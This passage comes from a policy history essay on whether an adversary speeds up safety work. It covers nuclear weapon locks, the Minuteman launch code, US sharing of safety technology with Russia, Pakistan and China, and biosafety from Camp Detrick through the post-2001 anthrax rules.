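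The services had resisted PALs because a lock might delay or prevent the use of a weapon. They came to accept them partly because the locks, which were meant to stop unauthorised use, also made weapons easier to disperse. In a crisis, commanders could spread locked weapons over many sites, where a Soviet strike was less likely to destroy them all, without the president losing control over their use.

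Fear of capture led to another precaution that was much worse for safety. Units in Europe kept explosive charges ready to destroy their weapons if an enemy was about to overrun the site. A 1960 Los Alamos study had found that, for some designs, an explosion in one weapon, accidental or deliberate, might endanger the weapons beside it. On a tour of the sites, Stevens admired how efficiently the troops practised the procedure, but he later thought about the damage that destroying many weapons at once would do.

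Sandia kept locks and accident devices separate in the hardware and assigned them to different departments. Stevens explains that an accident device should block the weapon for as long as possible, ideally until it is irrevocably on its way to the target, whereas a lock should come off soon after the authorisation arrives, so that the crew is ready to act.

### How quickly the locks arrived

Accounts of how long it took to introduce the locks range from months to decades, largely because they measure different things. Air Force units received the first kits about seven months after the funding became available, by Stevens's account, and some weapons had locks by the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. During the crisis, Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than allow an unauthorised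 launch.

Many weapons in Europe still lacked modern locks years after the programme's target of August 1964. When a conflict broke out in 1974 between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the defense secretary learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no PAL. Coverage was not complete until about 1976. Even in 1981, around half the American weapons in Europe had mechanical combination locks, a type Wiesner had recommended for certain bombs as a temporary measure. Navy weapons at sea had no PALs, and submarines relied on procedures that required most of the crew to take part in a launch.

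The locks still arrived faster than enhanced accident safety, but the gap is smaller than the story of the crash programme suggests.

| | Locks (PALs) | Enhanced accident safety (ENDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic idea or design | 1960 | 1968 to 1972 |
| Main early supporters | Congress's atomic energy committee and the White House | Engineers at Sandia |
| First weapons equipped | By October 1962 | 1976 |
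| Usual method | Kits for existing weapons | New weapons |
| Later coverage | All weapons in Europe by about 1976 | Half the stockpile in 1990 |

### The eight zeros

Locks for the long-range missiles in the United States took longer. In August 1963 officials put off a decision until they had a report on whether locks were feasible, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive Link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar at Princeton, later claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the locks did not really exist. By his account, crews had to set a code on a panel before a missile would accept a launch command, but until 1977 the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it.

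The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual shows the panel with all eight switches at zero and gives this as the setting "under normal conditions". That wording would allow a different code in wartime, but the launch checklist had no step for entering one. Blair also wrote that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the switches stayed at zero during the launch procedure.

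The strongest evidence comes from written records rather than memory. The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres. Crews must therefore have had the code until then, so it could not have stopped them from launching, whatever its digits were. Under a revised manual of March 1978, they had to enter an unlock code that would now come with the launch order. Blair is almost certainly right on the main point, though some retellings go further than he did. The zeros were on a panel in the launch centre, not on a PAL inside the warhead, and crews still had to turn their keys to launch.

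The 1977 change came from the command's plan to save money by employing fewer crews, and had little to do with any enemy. In return, the command would let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. That meant relaxing the two-person rule, so the command needed a technical barrier to compensate. According to Blair, crews had already been sleeping on duty for years.

### Which adversary mattered

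The history of Wilkes's switch is close to a controlled comparison, because the same device was proposed for two purposes. As protection against accidents, it was one item in a routine briefing, but as a way to control allied pilots, it drew the attention of three committees within about a year and led to a presidential order within two. A similar idea, the unique signal, became a standard part of accident safety only with ENDS in the 1970s. Safety work in general followed much the same pattern. According to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell 2011), a military commission in the late 1950s called for better safety in the sealed weapons, but most of the small changes that followed were meant to prevent deliberate misuse.

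Congress could picture a foreign pilot sitting above a live bomb much more easily than a melting circuit board. But the locks also had practical advantages. Crews could add them to existing weapons, the whole European programme cost about $23 million, and Wiesner could promise that readiness would not suffer. Rebuilding the stockpile for ENDS had none of these advantages. The comparison supports the view that an attacker attracts money and attention, but it does not show how much of the difference in support was due to the attacker and how much to the price.

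The Minuteman missile helps to separate the effects of the two adversaries, the unauthorised user and the Soviet Union. An unauthorised launch by an American crew would have been at least as disastrous as the theft of a bomb in Germany, yet Minuteman had no effective code until 1977. Part of the reason may be that officials trusted American officers more than allied ones. The missiles also had to be ready to launch at short notice, and a code might not have arrived in time. Concern about the unauthorised user brought locks more slowly where they interfered more with readiness against the Soviet Union.

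In principle, the Soviet threat was also a reason to prevent accidents, because either side might mistake an accident for an attack. That fear may have helped to end the airborne alert after the Thule accident. It did much less to improve the safety of weapons on aircraft waiting at the end of a runway, and many of those weapons still lacked ENDS two decades later.

### After the Cold War

If the Soviet threat had been the main obstacle, safety work should have become easier when the Soviet Union collapsed. It did in one respect, because the United States retired many of its older weapons, which removed a large part of the problem without any redesign. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a mid-1990s paper by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns on nuclear weapons, concluded that retirements had resolved most of the Drell panel's concerns and that all the weapons that would remain under the START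 II arms treaty were fully protected against accidental nuclear explosions. Plummer and Greenwood were less reassuring in 1998. They wrote that the oldest weapons still lacked the kind of strong link that responds to a coded signal, and had little room inside to add one.

But the same events also removed money and opportunities for improving safety. During the Cold War, each new weapon had been a chance to introduce better safety features, but the government cancelled all the new weapons in full development. It also stopped underground nuclear tests. After that, the laboratories declined to certify new weapons with major changes to their nuclear parts, so they dropped ideas such as a paste explosive. Because the threat, the budget and the testing rules all changed within a few years, nobody can tell what effect the end of the rivalry would have had by itself.

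Safety competed with cost after that. Weaver describes a programme to modernise the B61 bomb that included new strong and weak links but put aside more substantial improvements because they would take too much money and time. Specialists at a 2012 workshop were not very worried about the safety of existing warheads, and one said it was not something "I lose sleep over". They were more concerned about cost, command and control, and new security threats such as hacking.

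Knowledge was harder to preserve than hardware. The United States stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s, and work on the W76-1, a rebuilt warhead, began only in the mid-2000s. By then many of the experienced people had left or moved to other work, and the new engineers had to find out why their predecessors had made the safety decisions they did.

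## Secrecy, and sharing safety technology with a rival

American engineers spent two decades trying to get better safety devices into their own country's weapons. Other countries' bombs could also go off in a fire or fall into the wrong hands, and some of what the engineers had learned might have made those bombs safer. A government has reasons both to share such knowledge with a country it regards as an enemy and to keep it secret.

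### Reasons to help and reasons to refuse

Weaver calls safer weapons for everyone, adversaries included, "a noble goal", but a government could want them for entirely selfish reasons. An accidental nuclear explosion at a rival's air base could look like an attack, a disobedient missile crew could start a war that its own government didn't want, and a stolen weapon could go off anywhere. In the mid-1990s, studies by Sandia and a NATO research workshop concluded that the five recognised nuclear powers would benefit from discussing safety and security. They favoured informal contacts and concluded that a formal summit would be counterproductive.

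Officials who refuse to help a rival usually have one or more of four worries. One is that helping will reveal their own weaknesses, because an engineer who explains why a lock is hard to bypass also tells the listener where to start trying to bypass it.

Another worry is that safer weapons will encourage a riskier posture. American commanders valued locks partly because locked weapons were easier to disperse. Suppose a lock cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch from each weapon on alert by 90%. A rival that then put five times as many weapons on alert would still halve its total risk, but one that put twenty times as many on alert would double it. The studies Weaver cites also mention that an adversary's weapons might become more reliable or readier for use.

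Help can also look like approval of proliferation, particularly if the recipient has only just built a bomb and its neighbours are considering one. Finally, helping an enemy's weapons programme is politically dangerous at home, because someone will be blamed if a secret leaks, but nobody will get credit for an accident that the help prevented.

### Why complex devices are harder to share

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States has sometimes shared safety and security technology with rivals. He argues that it depends on how complex the technology is. A government can explain a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex device also requires passing on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that engineers gain from experience and can't fully write down. Engineers from the two countries have to work together for a long time to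 do this, and each side has to trust that the other isn't just there to spy. Ding expects a government that lacks this trust to withhold the technology, even if it would like its rival's weapons to be safer.

Early permissive action links (PALs) were fairly simple coded switches and combination locks. Designers later built them deep into the warhead so that a thief could not easily bypass them. An American who wanted to help another country install a modern PAL might therefore have to study that country's warhead or reveal something about an American one.

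Ding tested the argument on American dealings with the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963, China from 1990 to 1999, Pakistan from 1998 to 2003 and Russia from 1994 to 2007.

### A speech for the Soviet Union

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. He described American precautions against accidental and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, including the new locks, but gave away no designs. The Kennedy administration initiated the disclosure, hoping that Soviet officials would consider similar devices.

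Ding thinks this was enough because the locks were still simple, and a competent Soviet engineer who knew the idea could work out the rest. The episode shows that a government can share an idea with a rival despite intense hostility. It is weaker evidence about sharing technology, since a speech takes little effort and reveals very little.

### Russia's warheads after the Cold War

Thirty years later, Russian weapons scientists wanted much more than an idea. Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF, Russia's counterpart to Los Alamos, recalled the start of the cooperation with others in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023). He said that since the Chernobyl reactor disaster, most of these scientists had believed safety needed technical solutions as well as rules and organisation. He also thought the Americans were ahead.

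The two sides first worked together in 1992, on a container that would protect plutonium cores in an accident. That December, Russian visitors asked the Americans for talks about dismantling warheads. Washington was slow to respond, so Sandia started exchanges with its own money and the State Department's permission. When six Americans arrived for a meeting in Yekaterinburg in July 1993, their hosts greeted them with "Colleagues!" By the end of September, the laboratories had 40 joint projects under way, together worth only $500,000, and had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from Stanford's CISAC, describes four symposia on weapon safety and security between October 1993 and March 1994, while the governments were still preparing to negotiate.

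The formal agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, followed on December 16, 1994. In March 1996, a presidential directive set out American policy on cooperating with Russia on stockpile safety, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*.

This order of events fits Ding's argument well, since the engineers built trust before their governments signed anything. But Ilkaev also credited the leaders of both countries, whose approval let the scientists avoid most bureaucratic difficulties. David Nokes, who ran the early work at Sandia, remembered more obstruction. He said many officials in the American agencies still viewed Russia as the enemy.

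The agreement was also narrower than its name suggests. The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) allowed the United States and Russia to exchange only unclassified information. They could discuss safety during dismantlement, the protection of warheads "through external means", and what each country should allow people to publish about warhead design. External means include containers and guarded vaults, but not locks inside the warhead.

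### Goggles for Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the September 11 attacks, American officials feared that extremists might seize one, and Pakistan accepted help with guarding them. The officials also debated whether to supply permissive action links (PALs) and decided not to. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on other assistance, including training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

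The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was one obstacle, because it forbids its members to help additional countries acquire nuclear weapons and recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested one before 1967. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Their worry illustrates the trust Ding has in mind, because a recipient has to take more on faith with a sealed electronic device than with a pair of goggles it can inspect.

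### China and the Cox Report

China asked for help with PALs, the locks on nuclear weapons, long before Ding's case begins. In 1982 Harold Agnew, the physicist who had promoted PALs after touring European airfields, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. He had retired from running Los Alamos and went as a private citizen. He took his hosts' request to Washington, where the Department of Energy refused it, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, since China had tested a bomb in 1964 and so counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. American secrecy laws were probably a more serious obstacle.

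The account of the request comes from Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and led much of the cooperation, so he is well informed but also has a personal stake in the story.

By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China relied on careful handling rather than safe design to keep its warheads safe. The warheads did not appear to be one-point safe, so a crash or fire might produce a nuclear yield, and they apparently lacked insensitive high explosive. When Hecker visited China's weapons laboratory in Mianyang that October, his hosts were particularly interested in collaborating on weapon safety and security. He recommended the collaboration to the Department of Energy.

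The State Department chose to begin with non-proliferation and safeguards (measures to guard and account for nuclear material). Officials from six agencies and offices supervised the scientists' contacts, because much of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. According to Hecker, the laboratories lost their close ties with Chinese weapons scientists in the process. Joint projects on nuclear material began in 1997, and in June 1998, at a civilian institute in Beijing, the two countries demonstrated a complete system for protecting it.

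A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox then investigated Chinese acquisition of American technology. It had evidence from a Chinese informant who had approached the CIA in 1995 with documents about American warheads. The committee's report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that the committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence.

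Some of the alarm was justified. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, whose members included Sidney Drell, agreed that spying had given China classified information and had probably sped up parts of its weapons work. But it also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might be valuable for the safety and control of weapons. Congress ignored this advice. American agencies discouraged further contact, and China broke off all dealings with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

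An attempt to restart the exchanges failed in 2004 over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted the Americans to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The general insisted because many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and the country's weapons pioneers had lost respect as supposed copyists, even among friends and relatives. Domestic politics therefore kept both sides from resuming work that senior people in each weapons establishment wanted.

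### What four cases can establish

| Case | What the recipient wanted | What the United States shared | Relations between governments | Contact between engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | No known request | The idea of locks | Very hostile | Very little |
| China, 1990–1999 | Help with weapon safety and security | Ways to guard and account for nuclear material | Mixed, with fears of spying | Friendly but restricted |
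| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Help with guarding its weapons | Training and equipment, but no locks | Partners after 2001, with little trust | Little |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Safe containers and help with dismantlement | Unclassified safety and security technology | Unusually good at first | Extensive |

These cases fit Ding's argument, but they fit a simpler one about as well: governments will share an idea with anyone if doing so takes little effort, and save more demanding help for countries they are on good terms with. The most hostile of the four recipients got a speech, while the friendliest got years of joint work. It would be easier to separate the effects of technical complexity and political hostility with a case in which the device is complex and the engineers trust each other but their governments do not.

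By Hecker's account, Chinese and American scientists got on well in 1994, yet officials kept weapon safety out of their joint programme. Suspicion between the governments probably explains that decision. The spying scandal that ended the exchanges cannot, because the decision came more than four years before the Cox Report. With Pakistan the situation was nearly the opposite, since the governments were partners but the engineers hardly knew one another. That case supports Ding, although the treaty might have ruled out sharing locks anyway.

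Trust between engineers also depends on politics. Hecker hoped to build it through shared work on subjects such as nuclear waste and environmental science, then move on to weapon safety. American officials never gave the scientists enough freedom to test this. They gave much more in Russia, but the relationship broke down when hostility returned. In October 2012 Russia refused to renew the agreement behind the wider American programme for securing Russian weapons and materials, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. More of the cooperation lapsed soon afterwards. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reports that Russia's nuclear agency blamed the United States for cancelling scientists' visits in 2014.

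The recipients also wanted different things. Russia already had many of its own controls and wanted containers and dismantlement methods, whereas the argument over China and Pakistan was about devices inside the weapon. It isn't clear that the United States gave Russia anything as sensitive as what it withheld from the other two.

All four decisions also came from one country, with one set of secrecy laws and one Congress, so Russia's dealings with China are a useful addition. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes worked together from 1992 until at least 2020, which gave their scientists plenty of time to develop trust. Yet Hecker found in Russian sources that they had worked mainly on weapons science, and much less on safety or security. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, he suggested that Russia might have helped China with locks. If so, the American refusal did not keep the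 technology from China, and it left the United States out of the work.

Ding is probably right that complex devices require trust between engineers. The cases don't show that such trust is enough, and they suggest that hostile governments can prevent it from forming.

### Since the laboratories stopped talking

China improved its warheads without American help. It says it demonstrated insensitive high explosive in its last nuclear test, in July 1996. Its civilian nuclear agencies kept working with the Americans, who helped strengthen security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Hecker believes better practices spread from the civilian institutes to the weapons sites, but he admits that nobody on the American side knows how far, because direct contacts had ended.

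Terrorism eventually gave the United States and China a shared enemy. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they said it was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits to change their minds. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford researchers and Chinese weapons scientists studied the subject together. Brandt and Hecker explain that they largely avoided the problem of technology transfer by modelling threats and working out what a security system would need to do, since China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the history of PALs and suggests that talks about risk management or incident reporting may be safer than technical help.

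By 2026, Hecker judged that the United States and China had essentially no military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters. China now has perhaps 600 warheads, and the American government expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Hecker still thinks that the exchanges of the 1990s were the right policy and that the reaction to the Cox Report was a mistake that deprived the United States of a rare view into China's weapons programme. He sees little support in American politics for trying again.

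The remaining contacts are mostly unofficial. On July 28 and 29, 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts together at the nuclear security centre outside Beijing, as part of a series of talks held since 2018. They discussed using AI to detect intruders, security rules for small reactors, and norms against attacking peaceful nuclear facilities. Simon Thorpe of NTI argues that such meetings show how much the two sides can still agree on while official channels are down. Warhead safety, which China's weapons scientists had raised in 1994, was not a main theme.

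### Secrets at home

Fear of an enemy also restricts what a country tells its own citizens and inspectors. The American military often understated its nuclear accidents, according to Weaver. After some of them, officials told the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible". In 1969, Parker Jones wrote a memo about the Goldsboro crash that described how much had depended on a single switch. The public could not read it until 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a censored copy through a freedom of information request.

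Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time of the crash, knew about it and was frightened. The most senior officials could therefore learn about the danger despite the secrecy, which protected them from questions by people who might have kept pressing for repairs. Sandia briefed official visitors for years with little effect. Press coverage then helped get the SRAM-A missile taken off alert in 1990, although the end of the Cold War may also have helped.

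Secrecy can also mislead the experts. Most weapons engineers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that their designs were safe, and few outsiders knew enough to challenge them. Even the Atomic Energy Commission did not know that the Strategic Air Command was loading cores into bombs on alert. Hecker's group had a similar problem when it visited Mianyang in 1994. The Chinese laboratory appeared to regulate and inspect itself, and the Americans, who saw only what their hosts chose to show them, found nothing to contradict its claim to a good safety record.

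Some flaws stay hidden without anyone concealing them. In 2008 a crew went into a Minuteman silo in Wyoming to check a faulty sensor and found that, five days earlier, a fire had burned through cables leading to the missile without anyone knowing. More openness would not have revealed the fire sooner, though a better alarm might have.

Defenders of secrecy reply that some details are dangerous. Instructions for getting around a lock would help a thief, and a full account of how a warhead fails in a fire could help a saboteur or a country designing its own. Weaver accepts that some information must remain classified. But this justifies withholding particular drawings and codes, not hiding how often accidents happen or how serious they were.

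Governments can also show the details to outsiders who are bound to secrecy. The Drell panel, for example, published its main recommendations in 1990 without publishing the designs. These reviewers can judge the engineering, but the public has to trust the government's choice of reviewers and cannot tell what the reviewers were not shown.

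## Biological laboratories: accidents, weapons programmes and bioterrorism

Fear of an enemy produced some American rules for working with dangerous microbes but not others, which allows a comparison that nuclear weapons cannot offer. The Army developed the first set while making biological weapons at Camp Detrick in Maryland. Molecular biologists drew up the second in 1975 and 1976 with no enemy in mind. Congress added the third after somebody posted anthrax to news organisations and two senators in 2001. Biologists use "biosafety" to mean protection against infections and leaks, and "biosecurity" to mean protection against theft and misuse.

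| | Camp Detrick | Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | After the anthrax letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The Army | Civilian science agencies | Congress, mostly through health and security agencies |
| Main hazard | Infections among weapons workers | Possible dangers of newly combined genes | Theft and deliberate release |
| Main results | Sealed cabinets, safer procedures, building standards | Containment matched to risk, local review committees | Registration and vetting, new laboratories, vaccines |

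### The safety division at Camp Detrick

The Army opened Camp Detrick in 1943. Staff there grew dangerous microbes in much larger quantities than an ordinary laboratory would, and many caught the diseases they were working on. Some were left with chronic infections or permanent disabilities, according to *Pandora's Gamble* (2023), by the journalist Alison Young. Arnold Wedum, a physician with a doctorate in bacteriology, arrived in 1946 and became director of the safety division.

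By 1955 the division had 25 to 30 staff. Barbeito and Kruse, in *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, call it the largest biological safety organisation ever assembled, though both worked at Detrick and were hardly neutral. Its engineers helped develop airtight cabinets that people reached into through attached gloves, with filters and an incinerator to clean the exhaust air. Before production work with an infectious microbe began, staff checked the equipment for leaks and rehearsed the whole procedure many times with a substitute that did not cause the disease.

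Detrick also investigated accidents by repeating them. After someone dropped glass culture dishes and five people became infected, two safety officers dropped 20 similar dishes containing a substitute microbe. Their air samplers detected it 70 feet away in a hallway. Plastic dishes released less of the microbe when they fell, so Detrick switched to plastic. It also changed how staff cleaned up spills. The weapons programme found and fixed a flaw that the Soviet Union could not have exploited.

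This is probably partly because safety conflicted with the mission less in biological weapons work than in nuclear weapons. An extra safety device in a warhead, such as a second strong link, might stop it from detonating when ordered. In the biological programme, infections among laboratory staff delayed the work, so preventing them helped the mission. Wedum's opening address to the Army's first biological safety conference, in 1955, was called "The Role of Safety in the Biological Warfare Effort".

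The equipment's benefit is harder to judge. Detrick and New York University tried to identify the main causes of infections statistically, but they had too few data, even though staff cooperated and knew that nobody would punish them for reporting an exposure. Infections had fallen significantly by 1960, but Detrick's own safety staff credited better experimental vaccines, which most outside laboratories didn't have. The Army counted 456 occupational infections and three deaths in the programme between 1943 and 1969, when President Nixon ended it.

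Secrecy delayed the spread of what Wedum's group had learned. The 14 people at the 1955 conference came from three Army sites and needed secret clearances, and security officers had to approve their papers. From 1957 the organisers included unclassified sessions, and a safety director from the Department of Agriculture attended. By 1960 Detrick was sharing data with universities and companies, and one of its staff, G. Briggs Phillips, had visited 111 laboratories in 18 countries. Having an adversary had led to funding for useful safety research, but the earliest results took more than a decade to reach many of the civilians who could have used them.

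### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some researchers worried that a harmless bacterium might acquire dangerous genes and escape, although nobody had become ill as a result of the work. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, paid for the meeting together with the National Science Foundation.

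The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. They could use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that would not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 NIH turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and required local committees to review others, but they were binding only where NIH money was involved.

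Scientists had therefore halted promising research, and a government had written rules for it, in response to a danger that had no culprit and had harmed no one. This is a serious problem for the view that safety needs an enemy. Restraint was easier than usual, however, because the field was small and nearly all its leaders depended on a few public funders.

Asilomar was less independent of the Cold War than it looks. Much of the physical containment in the guidelines came from Detrick. A January 1976 paper by Wedum used Detrick's infection records to estimate how well laboratories at the strictest new level would work. Biologists could write their rules quickly without an adversary partly because the Army had already spent thirty years developing the equipment.

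Nobody can show that the guidelines prevented a disaster. Researchers did not find the illnesses they had feared, and NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. This would have happened whether the precautions had worked or the danger had been small all along.

Critics objected to the organisers' decision to limit the discussion to laboratory hazards and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect a month after the meeting, so the organisers may have thought that governments were dealing with the subject. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was then setting up a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Because the safety regime was designed without an adversary in mind, it offered no protection against such a programme.

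Another complaint, made by Senator Edward Kennedy, was that researchers had made public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with additional safeguards, which suggests that the scientists had less to fear from public involvement than many of them supposed. NIH continued to both fund and supervise the research, an arrangement that reformers were still trying to change fifty years later.

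### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Soviet government never withdrew that explanation. The KGB took away hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the military had been responsible. Two years later a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

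Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, said the leak happened because workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started the machinery without knowing it was missing. Engineers at other laboratories could have learned from this, but only if someone had been allowed to write it down and pass it on.

Detrick was also secret, so secrecy alone does not explain the difference. Wedum's division could investigate accidents without punishing those who reported them, and after 1957 it exchanged ideas with civilians. The Soviet programme violated a treaty, so an outside inspector checking for faulty filters would also have discovered the violation. Rivalry with the United States was the programme's justification, and the programme could survive only if it stayed secret.

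The rivalry was not solely to blame. The Soviet authorities also hid accidents in industries that had nothing to do with weapons, so they might have lied about a leak even from a vaccine factory. Many Soviet officials also wrongly believed that the United States had secretly continued its own weapons programme after 1969, and this belief was enough to keep the hazardous Soviet programme going.

### The anthrax letters and the money that followed

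The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from a few hundred million dollars in the 2001 fiscal year to more than $7 billion by 2005.

Congress concentrated on keeping pathogens away from people who might misuse them. A law of June 2002 required every laboratory to register any "select agents" it held, meaning microbes and toxins on a government list of dangerous agents. Anyone with access to them had to pass an FBI background check. No comparable attack has happened since, but such attacks were also extremely rare before 2001, so their absence is weak evidence that the rules worked.

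Much of the new research needed high-containment laboratories, those at the upper two of the four biosafety levels. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the number of registered level 3 laboratories rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It reported in 2007 that no single agency was responsible for tracking all of the country's high-containment laboratories. In 2009 it found that no single agency was responsible for determining how many the country needed or what combined risk they posed.

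Universities sometimes failed to report accidents even when the law required it. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University was infected with a select agent. The university did not tell the government until a small campaign group obtained its records the following year, and later paid a $1 million fine.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters had come from the US Army's own defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, formerly Camp Detrick. It named Bruce Ivins, a scientist there who worked on anthrax vaccines, as the sole attacker. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, and some of Ivins's colleagues never believed that he did it.

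If the FBI was right about Ivins, the government had trained and trusted the attacker to defend against such attacks. Ivins kept his access to dangerous pathogens for several years after Congress had required the new background checks. Expanding the research puts more people in his position. Suppose each person with access has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing a pathogen in a given year. Increasing the number of people with access from 1,000 to 10,000 would then raise the expected rate from one case a century to one a decade. Vetting would have to cut each person's risk by nine-tenths to restore the original rate.

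The investigation led to more security. According to *Pathogen Security*, the Defense Department issued a directive on safeguarding select agents, and the Army followed it with what it calls a biosurety programme. The programme takes its name from nuclear surety, along with the idea of continually assessing whether each person is reliable enough for the work.

### Live samples that should have been dead

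One of the failures after 2001 is a good test of whether having an enemy speeds up repairs in general. Laboratories often kill a microbe before sending it to colleagues, who can then study it with fewer precautions. If the killing fails, the recipients handle a live pathogen while thinking they are safe.

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, discovered that one of its bioterrorism laboratories had sent anthrax that might still be alive to less secure laboratories on the same campus. Dozens of staff may have been exposed. A year later the Defense Department found that Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, one of the three sites at the 1955 safety conference, had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing it was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories, in every state and several other countries, had received some. Nobody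 became ill in either case.

These laboratories had guards, locks, inventories and vetted staff, but none of these would have helped, because none can show whether the contents of a tube are dead. An inventory only records that the tube left the building, and a background check only shows that the sender is trustworthy.

In 2004, researchers at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, unknowingly worked with live anthrax from an outside supplier. GAO later counted 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories failed to kill a select agent completely. Federal rules did not set detailed requirements for checking that the agents were dead until 2017, about thirteen years after the Oakland incident. By contrast, Congress required background checks for everyone with access to select agents about eight months after the 2001 anthrax letters.

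This pattern fits the idea that an attacker redirects safety work instead of improving all of it. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the FBI already knew how to run background checks, while officials had to establish what counted as adequate proof for many different microbes and methods. The letters had also killed five people and the failed samples had killed nobody, so Congress might have hurried less over the samples even if an attacker had been responsible for them.

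### What the spending bought

Defenders of biodefence can point to benefits that do not depend on a terrorist attack. The government paid for a new smallpox vaccine in case somebody released the virus, and in 2022 doctors used it against an outbreak of mpox, a related disease that spread naturally. State laboratories got equipment and training for detecting an attack, both of which are also useful in an ordinary epidemic. Unlike fences and background checks, vaccines and disease surveillance protect people regardless of where an infection comes from.

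The expansion may also have improved containment. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010), a review of plans for a new Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, facilities and practices steadily improved as containment laboratories spread, and infections among staff fell significantly. New buildings are often safer than old ones, and biosafety officers bring good practices with them when they move between sites.

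How far infections fell is uncertain. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* argues that the true number of accidents is probably higher than the known one, because many places have no compulsory reporting and no penalty for staying silent. Even a real decline in minor infections would be weak evidence about the chance of a rare escape that starts an epidemic. That chance depends on the number of laboratories and how careful each one is. If the number triples and each becomes twice as safe, the total risk still rises by half.

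The select agent rules also brought an outside check that Sverdlovsk never had. Williams's *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research* reports that in 2019 the CDC found biosafety lapses at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, and the laboratory suspended its research on dangerous pathogens. An Army spokesperson said that no disease-causing material had turned up outside authorised areas. A civilian agency had stopped work at a military laboratory over a safety problem, using powers that Congress had expanded out of fear of terrorists. This is probably the best single argument that security legislation can help with safety, though the CDC had mishandled its own anthrax five years earlier.

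### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

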